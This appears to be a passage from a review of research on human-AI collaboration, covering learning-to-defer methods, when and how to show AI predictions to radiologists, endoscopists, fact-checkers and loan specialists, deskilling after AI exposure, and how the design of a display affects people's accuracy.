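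Martin's two measures, accuracy and self-knowledge, are somewhat better predictors of who gains from the AI. Among radiologists with similar self-knowledge, those one standard deviation more accurate when working alone gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation more closely gained 0.49 points more. These differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, but they are of little use for predicting one person's results because the measured gain had a standard deviation of 9.4 points from case to case. The link with self-knowledge also loses statistical significance under another common measure of calibration.

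A hospital could instead measure *w* for each radiologist, but detecting a three-point change in one person takes the same 780 cases, and each participant in this experiment read 50 or 60. A practical compromise is to start with the group's average and give more weight to each radiologist's own results as they accumulate. Yu and colleagues similarly adjusted each radiologist's estimate towards the group average to allow for chance.

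### Changes in how experts respond

The same expert may also respond differently after a year with the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI software to flag blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flags and others almost none.

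An estimate of *w* from the first year would describe radiologists who rejected flags two and a half times as often as they did later. It isn't clear whether *w* went up or down. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The software's interface also improved over the period. Most scans had no independent diagnosis to compare with, and fewer than 4% of patients had another scan within 30 days.

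Accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Among people who had labelled small photographs for a public dataset, they also found nine whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

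Mou and colleagues add a time index to the standard deferral rule, so the system defers at time *t* when *u*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *q*. They estimate *u*<sub>t</sub> with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. At each step the network receives the new case and whether the expert was right on the most recent case the system deferred. They tested the system on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the recorded curves of three of the labellers. Its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the labeller with the largest gain, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the labeller with the smallest. Replaying the labellers' real answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers from each.

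Most of the improvement came from learning *when* the expert tends to get worse. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert got worse at an unexpected time, increasing the improvement by as much as 0.58 points.

The tests with chest X-rays used a simulated radiologist. Mou and colleagues based the pattern of decline on a study of fatigue in trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. None of the simulated experts responds to advice, so the results can't show how well the rule would track changes in an expert who was coming to trust the AI more.

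The rule might still be adaptable to advised experts. If they saw the prediction on every deferred case, their recent record would reflect *w* instead of *u*, and the network could track that. But tracking requires feedback on whether the expert was right. Mou and colleagues tested feedback delays of ten cases, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. The system also gets no feedback on the expert from cases it keeps, so if it rarely defers, it won't detect when the expert's accuracy has recovered.

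### Changes in unaided skill

Experts who use AI regularly may also change how they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps. Once introduced, the software was on or off depending on the date. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

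This matters for any study that switches advice on and off at random. In the months after the software arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seems to add about 3 points. But the rate before anyone had used the software was 28.4%, and compared with that, the AI seems to subtract about 3 points. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how the apparent benefit of advice depends on when researchers measure *u*. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such software because exposure to it made doctors in the comparison group worse.

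The study by Budzyń and colleagues has a serious weakness. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme soon after the software arrived, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen a different mix of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations for the result. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it hypothesis-generating.

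Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics.

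The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a modest decline. They planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a five-point change, but the formula for comparing two separate sets of decisions gives about 1,370. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

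Exposure to AI could also lead a comparison to understate its benefit, if doctors learn from the AI and then perform better without it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, researchers who found no decline in a three-year study say that doctors with high detection rates kept up their improved performance when working without AI. The doctors alternated between working with and without it throughout, so the researchers could not separate the AI's direct effect from any skills it had taught.

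In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided skill needn't be harmful, since doctors may be shifting their attention to work the AI doesn't do. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. Those periods would also give a hospital an up-to-date estimate of *u*, though only for doctors who use AI the rest of the time.

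## How can a system learn both whom to ask and what to show them?

A system that can hide its prediction has to choose who decides each case and what that person sees. *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a single choice because advice can change which expert is best. Each action pairs an expert with either one source of extra information or no advice, so three experts and four sources give 15 possible actions.

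Advice here means anything the system could pass to the expert, such as a search result or a laboratory test. The model's own prediction is one example. An expert can be a person or a program, so a model that decides alone can also be one of the experts. Each pair has an expected cost:

probability of a wrong decision + expert's fee + source's fee

Before fees, the expected loss is 1 − *u* for an unaided expert, 1 − *w* for the same expert with the prediction, and 1 − *q* for the model alone. The ideal rule finds the option with the lowest loss plus fees for each expert, then picks the expert whose best option has the lowest total.

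The earlier specialist is right 82% of the time with or without the prediction, while the generalist improves from 78% to 86% with it. If both charge the same, the prediction is worth buying for the generalist at any price below 0.08. But the generalist should get the case only if the price is below 0.04, because the specialist's error rate is 18% and the advised generalist's is 14%. Between those prices, the system does better by sending the case to the specialist without buying the prediction.

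The system has to choose whom to ask and what kind of advice to show them before it has the advice itself. That makes sense when the advice is the result of a laboratory test that nobody has run yet. When the advice is the model's own prediction, the system can compute that prediction before choosing and take it into account, as the policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated did.

### Why two separate choices go wrong

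An obvious design uses one component, the router, to choose the expert and another to choose the best source to show each expert. The system uses an expert-source pair only if both components select it, so developers would train them by replacing each choice with a smooth penalty and multiplying the two penalties.

Suppose an expert's expected cost is *c*<sub>0</sub> without advice and *c*<sub>1</sub> with it. The second component gives the expert a score *t*, and a positive score means "show the advice". With exponential penalties, training looks for the *t* that minimises

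*c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*t*</sup> + *c*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>*t*</sup>

The best *t* has the right sign, so this component picks the option with the lower cost. But the router compares experts using the minimum, 2√(*c*<sub>0</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>), which depends on both costs.

| | Cost without advice | Cost with advice | Cheapest option | Score the router sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert one | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
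| Expert two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The right choice is expert one without advice, with a loss of 0.10. The router selects expert two, who has the lower score, and the loss doubles to 0.20. The 0.90 counts against expert one even though the system would never show that expert the advice.

More data would not help, because the wrong choice minimises the loss. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a broad family of such products fails this way. Logistic penalties, the other common choice, give scores of 0.33 and 0.28 in this example and lead to the same wrong answer. To avoid this error, the router's score for an expert must depend only on that expert's lowest-cost option.

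With human experts, this flaw would penalise people who do well alone but are easily misled. Suppose one radiologist errs on 10% of cases when working alone and 30% when shown the prediction, while another errs on 16% either way. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.32, so the router picks the second radiologist, even though the first would make fewer mistakes if the prediction were hidden.

### Estimating the cost of each pair

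The version of *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* that Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning avoids the problem by scoring every pair directly. It gives each pair its own output, extending Mozannar and Sontag's network, which has one extra output for "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, this approach reaches the ideal rule.

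It is less efficient when developers have recorded advised decisions on only some cases. If they recorded them on a random quarter of cases, each of those cases has to count four times to stand in for the rest. The estimated cost then rises or falls with the number of cases that happened to include advice, even if the expert's error rate stays the same.

The revised paper proposes a different method, called reference-conditional classification. It starts with a reference, which is one chosen expert working without advice. For each kind of case, the system learns how often the reference errs. For every other pair, it learns two error rates, one for cases the reference gets right and one for cases the reference gets wrong. If these are 0.1 and 0.6, and the reference errs 20% of the time, the pair's error rate is

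0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

The system adds the fees and picks the pair with the lowest total. On a new case it doesn't know whether the reference would be right, so it estimates all three rates from the case itself.

This saves data because the reference's decisions are available on every training case, even those without advised decisions. Suppose there are 1,000 similar cases, and the developers recorded advised decisions on 100 of them. Advised decisions are wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The reference erred on 20% of all 1,000 cases but, by chance, on 30 of the 100. A simple average over the 100 cases would put the advised error rate at about 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. The new method uses the reference's error rate over all 1,000 cases and gets the correct answer, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

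This helps more when the reference's mistakes better predict the other pair's. With the rates above, it can remove at most a quarter of the variance of the simple average. Montreuil and colleagues simulated a stronger link, with error rates of 10% when the reference was right and 90% when it was wrong. With advice recorded on a quarter of cases, the variance fell by about 48%. When both error rates were 50%, there was no gain.

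### Experiments with programs as experts

All the experts in the main experiments were programs. The first experiment used FEVER, a collection of factual claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The experts were two Qwen3 language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The advice was one, three or five retrieved passages, or passages found with a reworded search. The researchers trained the system on 11,250 claims and evaluated it on another 3,750.

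The best advice differed between experts. In the paper's first version, all three were right on about a third of claims without passages, roughly what guessing would give. DeBERTa did best with one passage, at 42.9%. The larger Qwen model gained nothing from one passage but reached 41.1% with five.

The second experiment, Sensitive, tested fraud detection on online payment records. The experts were a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had a restricted view of the transaction, and the system could incur a penalty to reveal contact, payment, device and identity details in turn. The system trained on 8,000 transactions and was evaluated on another 4,000.

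The table gives the average cost per case, including fees. The researchers multiplied the basic advice fees by different amounts to see how the system would respond. Standard deferral chooses an expert but never gives advice.

| Task and advice fee | Reference-conditional | Pairs scored directly | Standard deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, free | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.627 |
| FEVER, 2 times basic fee | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
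| FEVER, 10 times basic fee | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Sensitive, free | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.273 |
| Sensitive, 0.2 times basic fee | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.273 |
| Sensitive, 5 times basic fee | 0.266 | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Choosing the advice as well as the expert clearly helped when the penalty for using advice was low, although the FEVER system still got about half the claims wrong. In the last row, the new method used no advice and still beat standard deferral by 0.007, so some of its advantage must come from how it learns to choose an expert.

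The smaller differences between the first two columns are less certain. The researchers also used the evaluation cases to choose which stage of training to keep, which probably makes the figures a little too good.

They also tested how much data this saved by fixing the number of times the system could request advice during training. On Sensitive, 8,000 requests could cover all four sources for 2,000 transactions or one source for each of 8,000. Requesting one source per transaction gave a cost of 0.256, compared with 0.263 for requesting all four. Requesting all four for all 8,000 transactions took 32,000 requests and gave a cost of 0.252. On FEVER, spreading about 11,250 requests over all the claims gave a cost of 0.601, compared with 0.627 for concentrating them on fewer claims. With the fewest requests on FEVER, however, scoring pairs directly did best.

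Spreading the requests also gave the system four times as many labelled cases and unaided decisions to learn from. The comparison leaves out the cost of collecting them, though both can be expensive in medicine.

### From programs to people

Unlike a person, a program can judge the same case with each source without remembering its earlier answers. People are also far more expensive to consult. The Sensitive run with 8,000 requests used 24,000 advised decisions and 24,000 unaided ones, whereas the whole experiment by Agarwal and colleagues produced about 21,000 readings.

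The new method may still suit hospitals better than one would expect from these numbers, because the model can serve as the reference if the model deciding alone is one of the experts. A hospital can easily run the model on every old case with a known diagnosis. With the model as the reference, the other two rates are the advised radiologist's error rates when the model is right and when it is wrong. Radiologists can supply these by reading each case once, with the prediction displayed.

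Experiments on automation bias report such rates. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists erred on 17.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 54.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would err on about 21% of mammograms when advised by a tool that is right 90% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues haven't tested the method in this way, and a real system would need separate rates for different kinds of case.

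The hospital would also have to assign advised readings to cases at random, or with known probabilities that don't depend on the outcome. Records from ordinary use could mislead the system if doctors consult the tool mainly when they are unsure. Their error rate with advice would then look high because those cases were hard.

A larger problem is that the method assumes each expert's error rates stay fixed, although they can shift as the expert comes to trust the tool. Mou and colleagues' time-dependent rule lets unaided experts' error rates change over time, but it trains on many decisions from each point in a working session. Recording those decisions separately for every source would multiply the data needed.

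### Learning to ask

Learning to ask, a method proposed in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, avoids having to predict how people respond to advice because the expert gives information to the model instead. A standard model handles most cases alone. For the others, the system asks an expert for input, and a second, "enriched" model uses both the case and that input to make the final decision. The input can be a diagnosis, a degree of confidence or a fact that only the expert knows, such as what the patient said.

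The system asks the expert when the enriched model's expected error is lower than the standard model's by more than a threshold, which it sets to stay within a budget of questions. The expert never sees a prediction, so *w* is irrelevant, and the enriched model can learn from unaided judgments. But a hospital that wants a radiologist to make the final decision can't use this design as it stands.

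Learning to ask makes a single yes-or-no choice, whereas Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses among several experts and sources. Learning to ask also has a weaker mathematical guarantee. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only if some available policy makes no mistakes, while Montreuil and colleagues' guarantee also covers tasks where errors are unavoidable.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* tests the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. The task was to say whether the patient was free of four conditions. Learning to ask did about as well as standard deferral when the expert's input was a simulated yes-or-no answer, and up to about 5% better when the input was the share of physicians who reported each condition. The second comparison favors learning to ask, because the shares pool the opinions of several physicians while standard deferral received one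 simulated opinion. Even with that advantage, the system beat both the expert and the model only when it asked about at least 95% of the images.

### A test with people

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, tested a simpler version of the problem on people. A person always makes the decision, and the system chooses only whether to show them the model's output. The ideal policy shows the output where *w* − *u* is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can be shown, the policy starts with the cases where *w* − *u* is largest.

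Giacchetta and colleagues learned this policy without repeated readings, using data in which different people had judged each case with and without the output. Their policy therefore fits an average person and can't be used to identify who would benefit more than others.

The policy was first tested on stored decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without the model's label and 76% with it. Showing the label on no more than 30% of emails, chosen by the policy, raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed the label where a classifier was least certain, never did better than showing no labels. Uncertainty indicates that a case is hard, but advice may not help people decide it.

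Giacchetta and colleagues then recruited 545 participants to judge 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs each. The policy determined when some participants saw advice, while the others decided when to request it. On photographs, the policy group was more accurate, at 80% against 77%. On emails, the policy group scored 82% and the other group 83%, a difference that chance could easily explain. No group worked without advice or always saw it, so the study can't show whether the policy was better than those simpler arrangements.

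Participants judging emails gave the same answer as the model 96% of the time when they had requested its label, but only 85% of the time when it appeared unrequested. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen to get it. Or people may have asked for help mainly when they had no firm opinion. In either case, an error rate measured with requested advice may not apply to a system that decides when to show advice.

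If the model's label had replaced participants' answers on every email where the policy showed it, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85%. The policy could only show or hide the label. A system that chose both whom to ask and what to show them, with the model as one of the experts, could have let the model decide those emails alone.

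## Can disclosure be designed without modelling the expert's reasoning?

A system that advises an expert can show or hide a probability, but it can also round the number, sort cases into red, yellow and green, or give only a yes or a no. There are too many such designs to test individually, and predicting how people would respond to each seems to require a model of how they reason. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky try to avoid both problems by measuring a single curve and calculating the best design from it. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.

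The screen shows a probability *p*, for example that a statement is true. V(*p*) is the chance that a person who sees *p* classifies the case correctly. This is advised accuracy, *w*, measured separately at each value of *p*. V(*p*) already includes any effect of people distrusting the number, trusting it too much or no longer checking facts because of it. Economists call this kind of measurement a sufficient statistic, because the designer needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour.

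### When one curve is enough

The method assumes that a signal affects people's accuracy only through the *p* it implies, so neither the wording nor the spread of cases behind the number should matter. Suppose the display reveals only that a statement belongs to a group, half of which the AI rates at 50% and half at 90%. The average is 70%, so under this assumption people should be exactly as accurate as they are on a statement the AI rates at 70%.

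This is true of an ideal reasoner whose evidence is conditionally independent of the AI's, even if that reasoner decides how hard to work after seeing *p*. The assumption also allows for a good deal of bad reasoning, because it holds for people who give the two sources the wrong weights, as in Grether's model, provided their own evidence doesn't depend on the signal in some other way.

It usually fails when a person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. The paper gives an extreme counterexample, in which the person and the AI always arrive at the same probability. If the display reveals that the AI's probability is 50%, the person's is 50% too, and they are right half the time. If the display instead reveals only that the AI's probability is either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, *p* is still 50%, but the person's own evidence is now conclusive, so they are right every time.

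*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also criticizes the sufficient-statistic approach for leaving out conditionally dependent signals. That matters for radiologists, but the dependence was modest in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment, where the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

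Even with heavy overlap, a designer can compare automation with showing *p*, because both accuracies can be calculated directly from the data. The designer needs the assumption to predict what people would do with a display that nobody has tried.

### From the curve to a design

A system that decides a case itself picks the likelier answer. If its probabilities are calibrated, it is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If it hands the case to a person and shows them *p*, they are right with probability V(*p*). So the system should

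automate when V(*p*) < max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

This is the usual deferral rule with *w* in place of *u*. The designer must still decide whether to show people the exact *p* on the remaining cases or something less precise.

A vaguer display merges cases that the AI rates differently. For example, the AI might rate two equally common groups of statements at 24% and 81%. In the experiment, the estimated curve was 73% at the lower value and 79% at the higher one, so people who see the exact numbers would average 76%. If the display merged the groups, people would know only that *p* was 52.5% on average, where the curve is at about 63%. Merging would lose 13 points because the curve is lower between the two values.

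A curve is convex if, between any two of its points, it never rises above the straight line joining them. If V is convex, merging cases can't raise accuracy. The largest of V(*p*), *p* and 1 − *p* is then convex too, so merging can't raise accuracy when automation is allowed either. The best design automates the cases selected by the rule and shows the exact *p* for the rest. If V weren't convex, perhaps because confident predictions made people stop putting in effort, a vaguer display could raise accuracy.

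The measured curve is at 62% when *p* is 50%, stays fairly flat nearby, and rises towards both ends. The accuracy of automation forms a sharper V, from 50% in the middle to 100% at either end. The two curves cross when *p* is 33% and 69%.

- At a *p* of 81%, the AI alone is right 81% of the time and people who see the number are right 79% of the time. The system should automate.
- At a *p* of 57%, the AI alone is right 57% of the time and people are right 64% of the time. The system should hand over the case and show "57%".

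An ideal reasoner could always copy the AI, so their curve would never fall below the automation line. People's curve does fall below it, so they must be responding too weakly to confident predictions.

### A test with fact-checkers

To estimate the curve, the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults in July 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judged 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of true and false claims based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers recalibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each statement whether they had been right. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%.

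In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then used the curve to predict the accuracy of several designs, which they registered before testing. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show *p* on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
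| Automate confident cases, hide *p* on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see *p* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without a prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The paper's three "stoplight" signals were average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%. When the system hid *p*, people still knew what share of the statements they were judging was true.

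Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, but the five designs differ by only 6 points, and the prediction for people who always see *p* is just their accuracy in the first stage. The two largest errors were in opposite directions, so the curve implied that showing *p* would add 6.2 points when people decide everything, when it added only about 3.5. A designer who relied on the predictions would have chosen well but expected nearly twice the actual benefit from showing the AI's output.

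This error probably arises partly because statements on which the AI is confident also seem to be slightly easier for people, so people who weren't shown a prediction did better than the curve implied.

Once the system automated the confident cases, showing people *p* on the others added only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. The curve is nearly flat across those cases, so the exact value of *p* hardly matters. People spent an average of 16 seconds per statement when the system hid *p* and 20 seconds when it showed *p*, counting automated statements as zero, partly because the design that hides *p* automates slightly more cases.

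Both designs with automation beat the AI alone by about 1.5 points, because people did better than it on the cases where it was unsure. Asking people for their assessments and having a program combine them with *p* would have added little, since the researchers estimated that the best such program would reach 75.3%.

If people respond too weakly to the AI, a designer might exaggerate its confidence to compensate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated the effect of displaying 100% whenever *p* was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower, with smaller distortions in between. Predicted accuracy with an honest display was 73.5%. With the distorted display, it would be 74.7% if people kept taking the numbers at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they had learned what the numbers meant.

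### How much less people checked

Confident predictions made people work less, an effect economists call effort crowd-out. In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when *p* was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second stage, participants who decided every statement used outside sources for 63% of them when they saw *p* and 69% when they didn't.

The loss of effort did little damage to participants' own judgment. The chance that a participant's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by an estimated 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on the rare statements the AI rated below 25%. The loss of effort was too small to produce a hump in the curve.

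### What people infer from being handed a case

Ordinary deferral methods treat a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, regardless of which other cases the system automates. An appendix to the paper shows why this assumption can fail. Suppose the system labels every statement with a *p* above 58% as true and hands the rest to people without showing *p*. In the whole database, 65% of statements are true, so someone who can't decide should guess "true". A smaller share of the remaining statements are true, and someone who knows this should be more willing to answer "false".

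An ordinary method would use people's accuracy on these same statements when they saw the full mix without a prediction, which was 61.2%. The curve predicts 65.3% because it accounts for the change in people's expectations. This 4.1-point difference is larger than the whole gain from automation in the experiment.

The experiments did not include this one-sided design, but the stoplight is a related test. On statements in its lowest group, people without a prediction were right about 61% of the time. People who learned that the group averaged 24% were right 73% of the time, as the curve had predicted. For the middle group, both methods predicted 64%. Ordinary methods therefore seem to go wrong mainly when the mix of answers in the delegated cases is very different from that in the full set.

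Screening software that clears normal scans produces such a mix, because disease is more common among the scans left for radiologists. Even unaided accuracy, *u*, then depends on the deferral rule, so a hospital would need to measure it again whenever it changes the rule. The prediction of 65.3% also assumes that people know how common each answer is among the cases they receive. A hospital would have to tell radiologists this or wait for them to work it out.

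### Overconfidence or distrust?

The curve shows that people respond too weakly to the AI, but not whether they trust it too little or themselves too much. Participants showed clear signs of overconfidence in the first stage, where 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the answers of people who saw no prediction to estimate how strong participants' own evidence was. They then compared how participants combined that evidence with *p* with how an ideal reasoner would. Correcting only the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting only the distrust of the AI. An ideal reasoner would gain 2.2 points. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way.

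In terms of Grether's weights, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own nearly full weight. A weight of 1.6 means that someone whose own evidence justifies 70% confidence treats it as if it justified 80%. Teaching these fact-checkers that the AI is reliable would help little, since they already give its evidence nearly the right weight. They would benefit more from learning how often they are wrong.

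Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two studies also measured confidence differently. The radiology study compared each radiologist's stated probabilities with and without the AI, so overconfidence that affected both would largely cancel out. But the weight on the radiologists' own evidence was still below 1 when the study corrected the unaided probabilities for miscalibration, so the measurement method probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

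### Replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model

Under the method's assumption, V describes people rather than a particular AI, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting anyone. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, web access, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and applied the curve from 2024 to its probabilities.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
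| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see *p* (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and people (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best design still assigns about one case in seven to people, but this raises accuracy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of those cases are close to where the two curves cross, so people do only slightly better than the AI on them. Requiring a person to make every decision would lower accuracy, compared with the best mix, by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and 3.7 points with Sol.

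Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

People may add even less than the estimated 0.4 points. The 2024 participants may have done better than GPT-4o when it was unsure because they could search the web and it couldn't. Sol can look up the same Wikipedia pages they used. If Sol is still unsure after reading them, people may be unsure too, and the old curve would overstate their accuracy on those cases.

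### When a yes or no beats a probability

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that a vaguer display can do better than full disclosure. They asked 149 American loan specialists to approve or deny real loan applications whose outcomes were known. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions. In one, they saw the AI's probability that the applicant would repay on time. In three others, they saw only whether that probability was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

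| What specialists saw with the application | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The yes-or-no signal with a 50% threshold beat the full probability by 4 points, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. The signals with 30% and 70% thresholds did no better than the full probability.

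Removing information can help people who give the AI too little weight. A specialist who doubts the AI may not approve an applicant with a score of 55%. The message "above 50%" covers that applicant and others at 80% or 95%, so it is stronger evidence than 55% alone and may persuade the specialist to approve them all, including the applicant at 55%. Approving that applicant is the right decision if the AI has already taken everything relevant into account.

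In this experiment, the AI used all the details that specialists saw, and their judgment didn't help predict repayment once the AI's score was known. The best decision was always to follow the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists therefore didn't need the exact probability, and the best display was the one that led them to follow the AI most often. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method for settings where a person must make the final decision. If automation were allowed, automating the decision would beat all five displays.

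The fact-checkers did have information that GPT-4o lacked, so the exact probability could help them decide when to rely on their own research and when to accept the AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked this explanation by asking which display would make their participants agree with the AI most often, whether or not it was right. The curve for agreement was not convex, and the display that maximised agreement was a yes-or-no signal with a threshold of about 52%, the same kind of display that the loan experiment favoured.

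The experiments also differ in that the loan specialists were professionals who saw a worded message, while the fact-checkers were members of the public who saw a number. No experiment has varied only whether people know something the AI doesn't. The two findings are also less opposed than they seem, since the fact-checkers did as well with the three-signal stoplight as with the full probability.

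Dreyfuss and Hoong don't need to know which bias specialists have either. Instead of the assumption about *p*, they assume that a higher score never makes a specialist less willing to approve a loan, and they allow the specialist's evidence to overlap with the AI's. They prove that, under some further conditions, the best yes-or-no threshold is close to the one the AI would use if it decided alone.

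That threshold is the same for everyone, although specialists responded very differently to the signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points and would move 45% of them away from the 50% threshold. For that estimate, they had to model how each specialist combines the application with the AI's signal. Among the fact-checkers, tailoring the design to groups with different skill, effort or confidence would add at most half a point.

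## How do learning-to-advise systems model the person they advise?

Learning-to-advise systems, unlike designs based only on measured accuracy, use a model of the person to determine when to give advice, what to recommend and sometimes how much confidence to display. The person makes every final decision.

Advice has a cost even when it costs nothing to produce, because someone who sees an answer that contradicts their own has to stop and reconsider. A system should therefore advise when

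expected gain from switches > chance of disagreement × cost of reconsidering

Suppose the model is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases of some kind (*q* = 0.85), the person alone is right on a fraction *u* of them, and their errors are independent. The person switches to the model's answer in 40% of disagreements, whoever is right, and each disagreement counts as much as a tenth of an error. The gain in accuracy is then 0.4 × (*q* − *u*), and the chance of disagreement is *q*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *q*).

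| Unaided accuracy, *u* | Gain from switches | Chance of disagreement | Cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0.029 | Stay silent |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.43 | 0.043 | Advise |

The two sides are equal when *u* is about 0.77. If the person is right between 77% and 85% of the time, the system should give no advice, even though it is more accurate than the person.

The average switching rate alone doesn't determine whether the system should advise. Suppose the person with *u* = 0.80 switches in 50% of disagreements when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. They switch slightly less often overall, in 38% of disagreements, but the gain is now 0.061, so the system should advise.

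### Predicting whether people will accept advice

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, built an algorithm called TeamRules that gives advice in the form of short if-then rules. Its designers first record one person's unaided decisions, their confidence in each, and whether they accept advice that contradicts them. From these records they train a "discretion model", which estimates the probability *p* that this person will accept contradictory advice on a given case. TeamRules then looks for the set of rules that minimises the total, over all training cases, of

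*p* × [wrong answer] + *c* × [advice contradicts the person]

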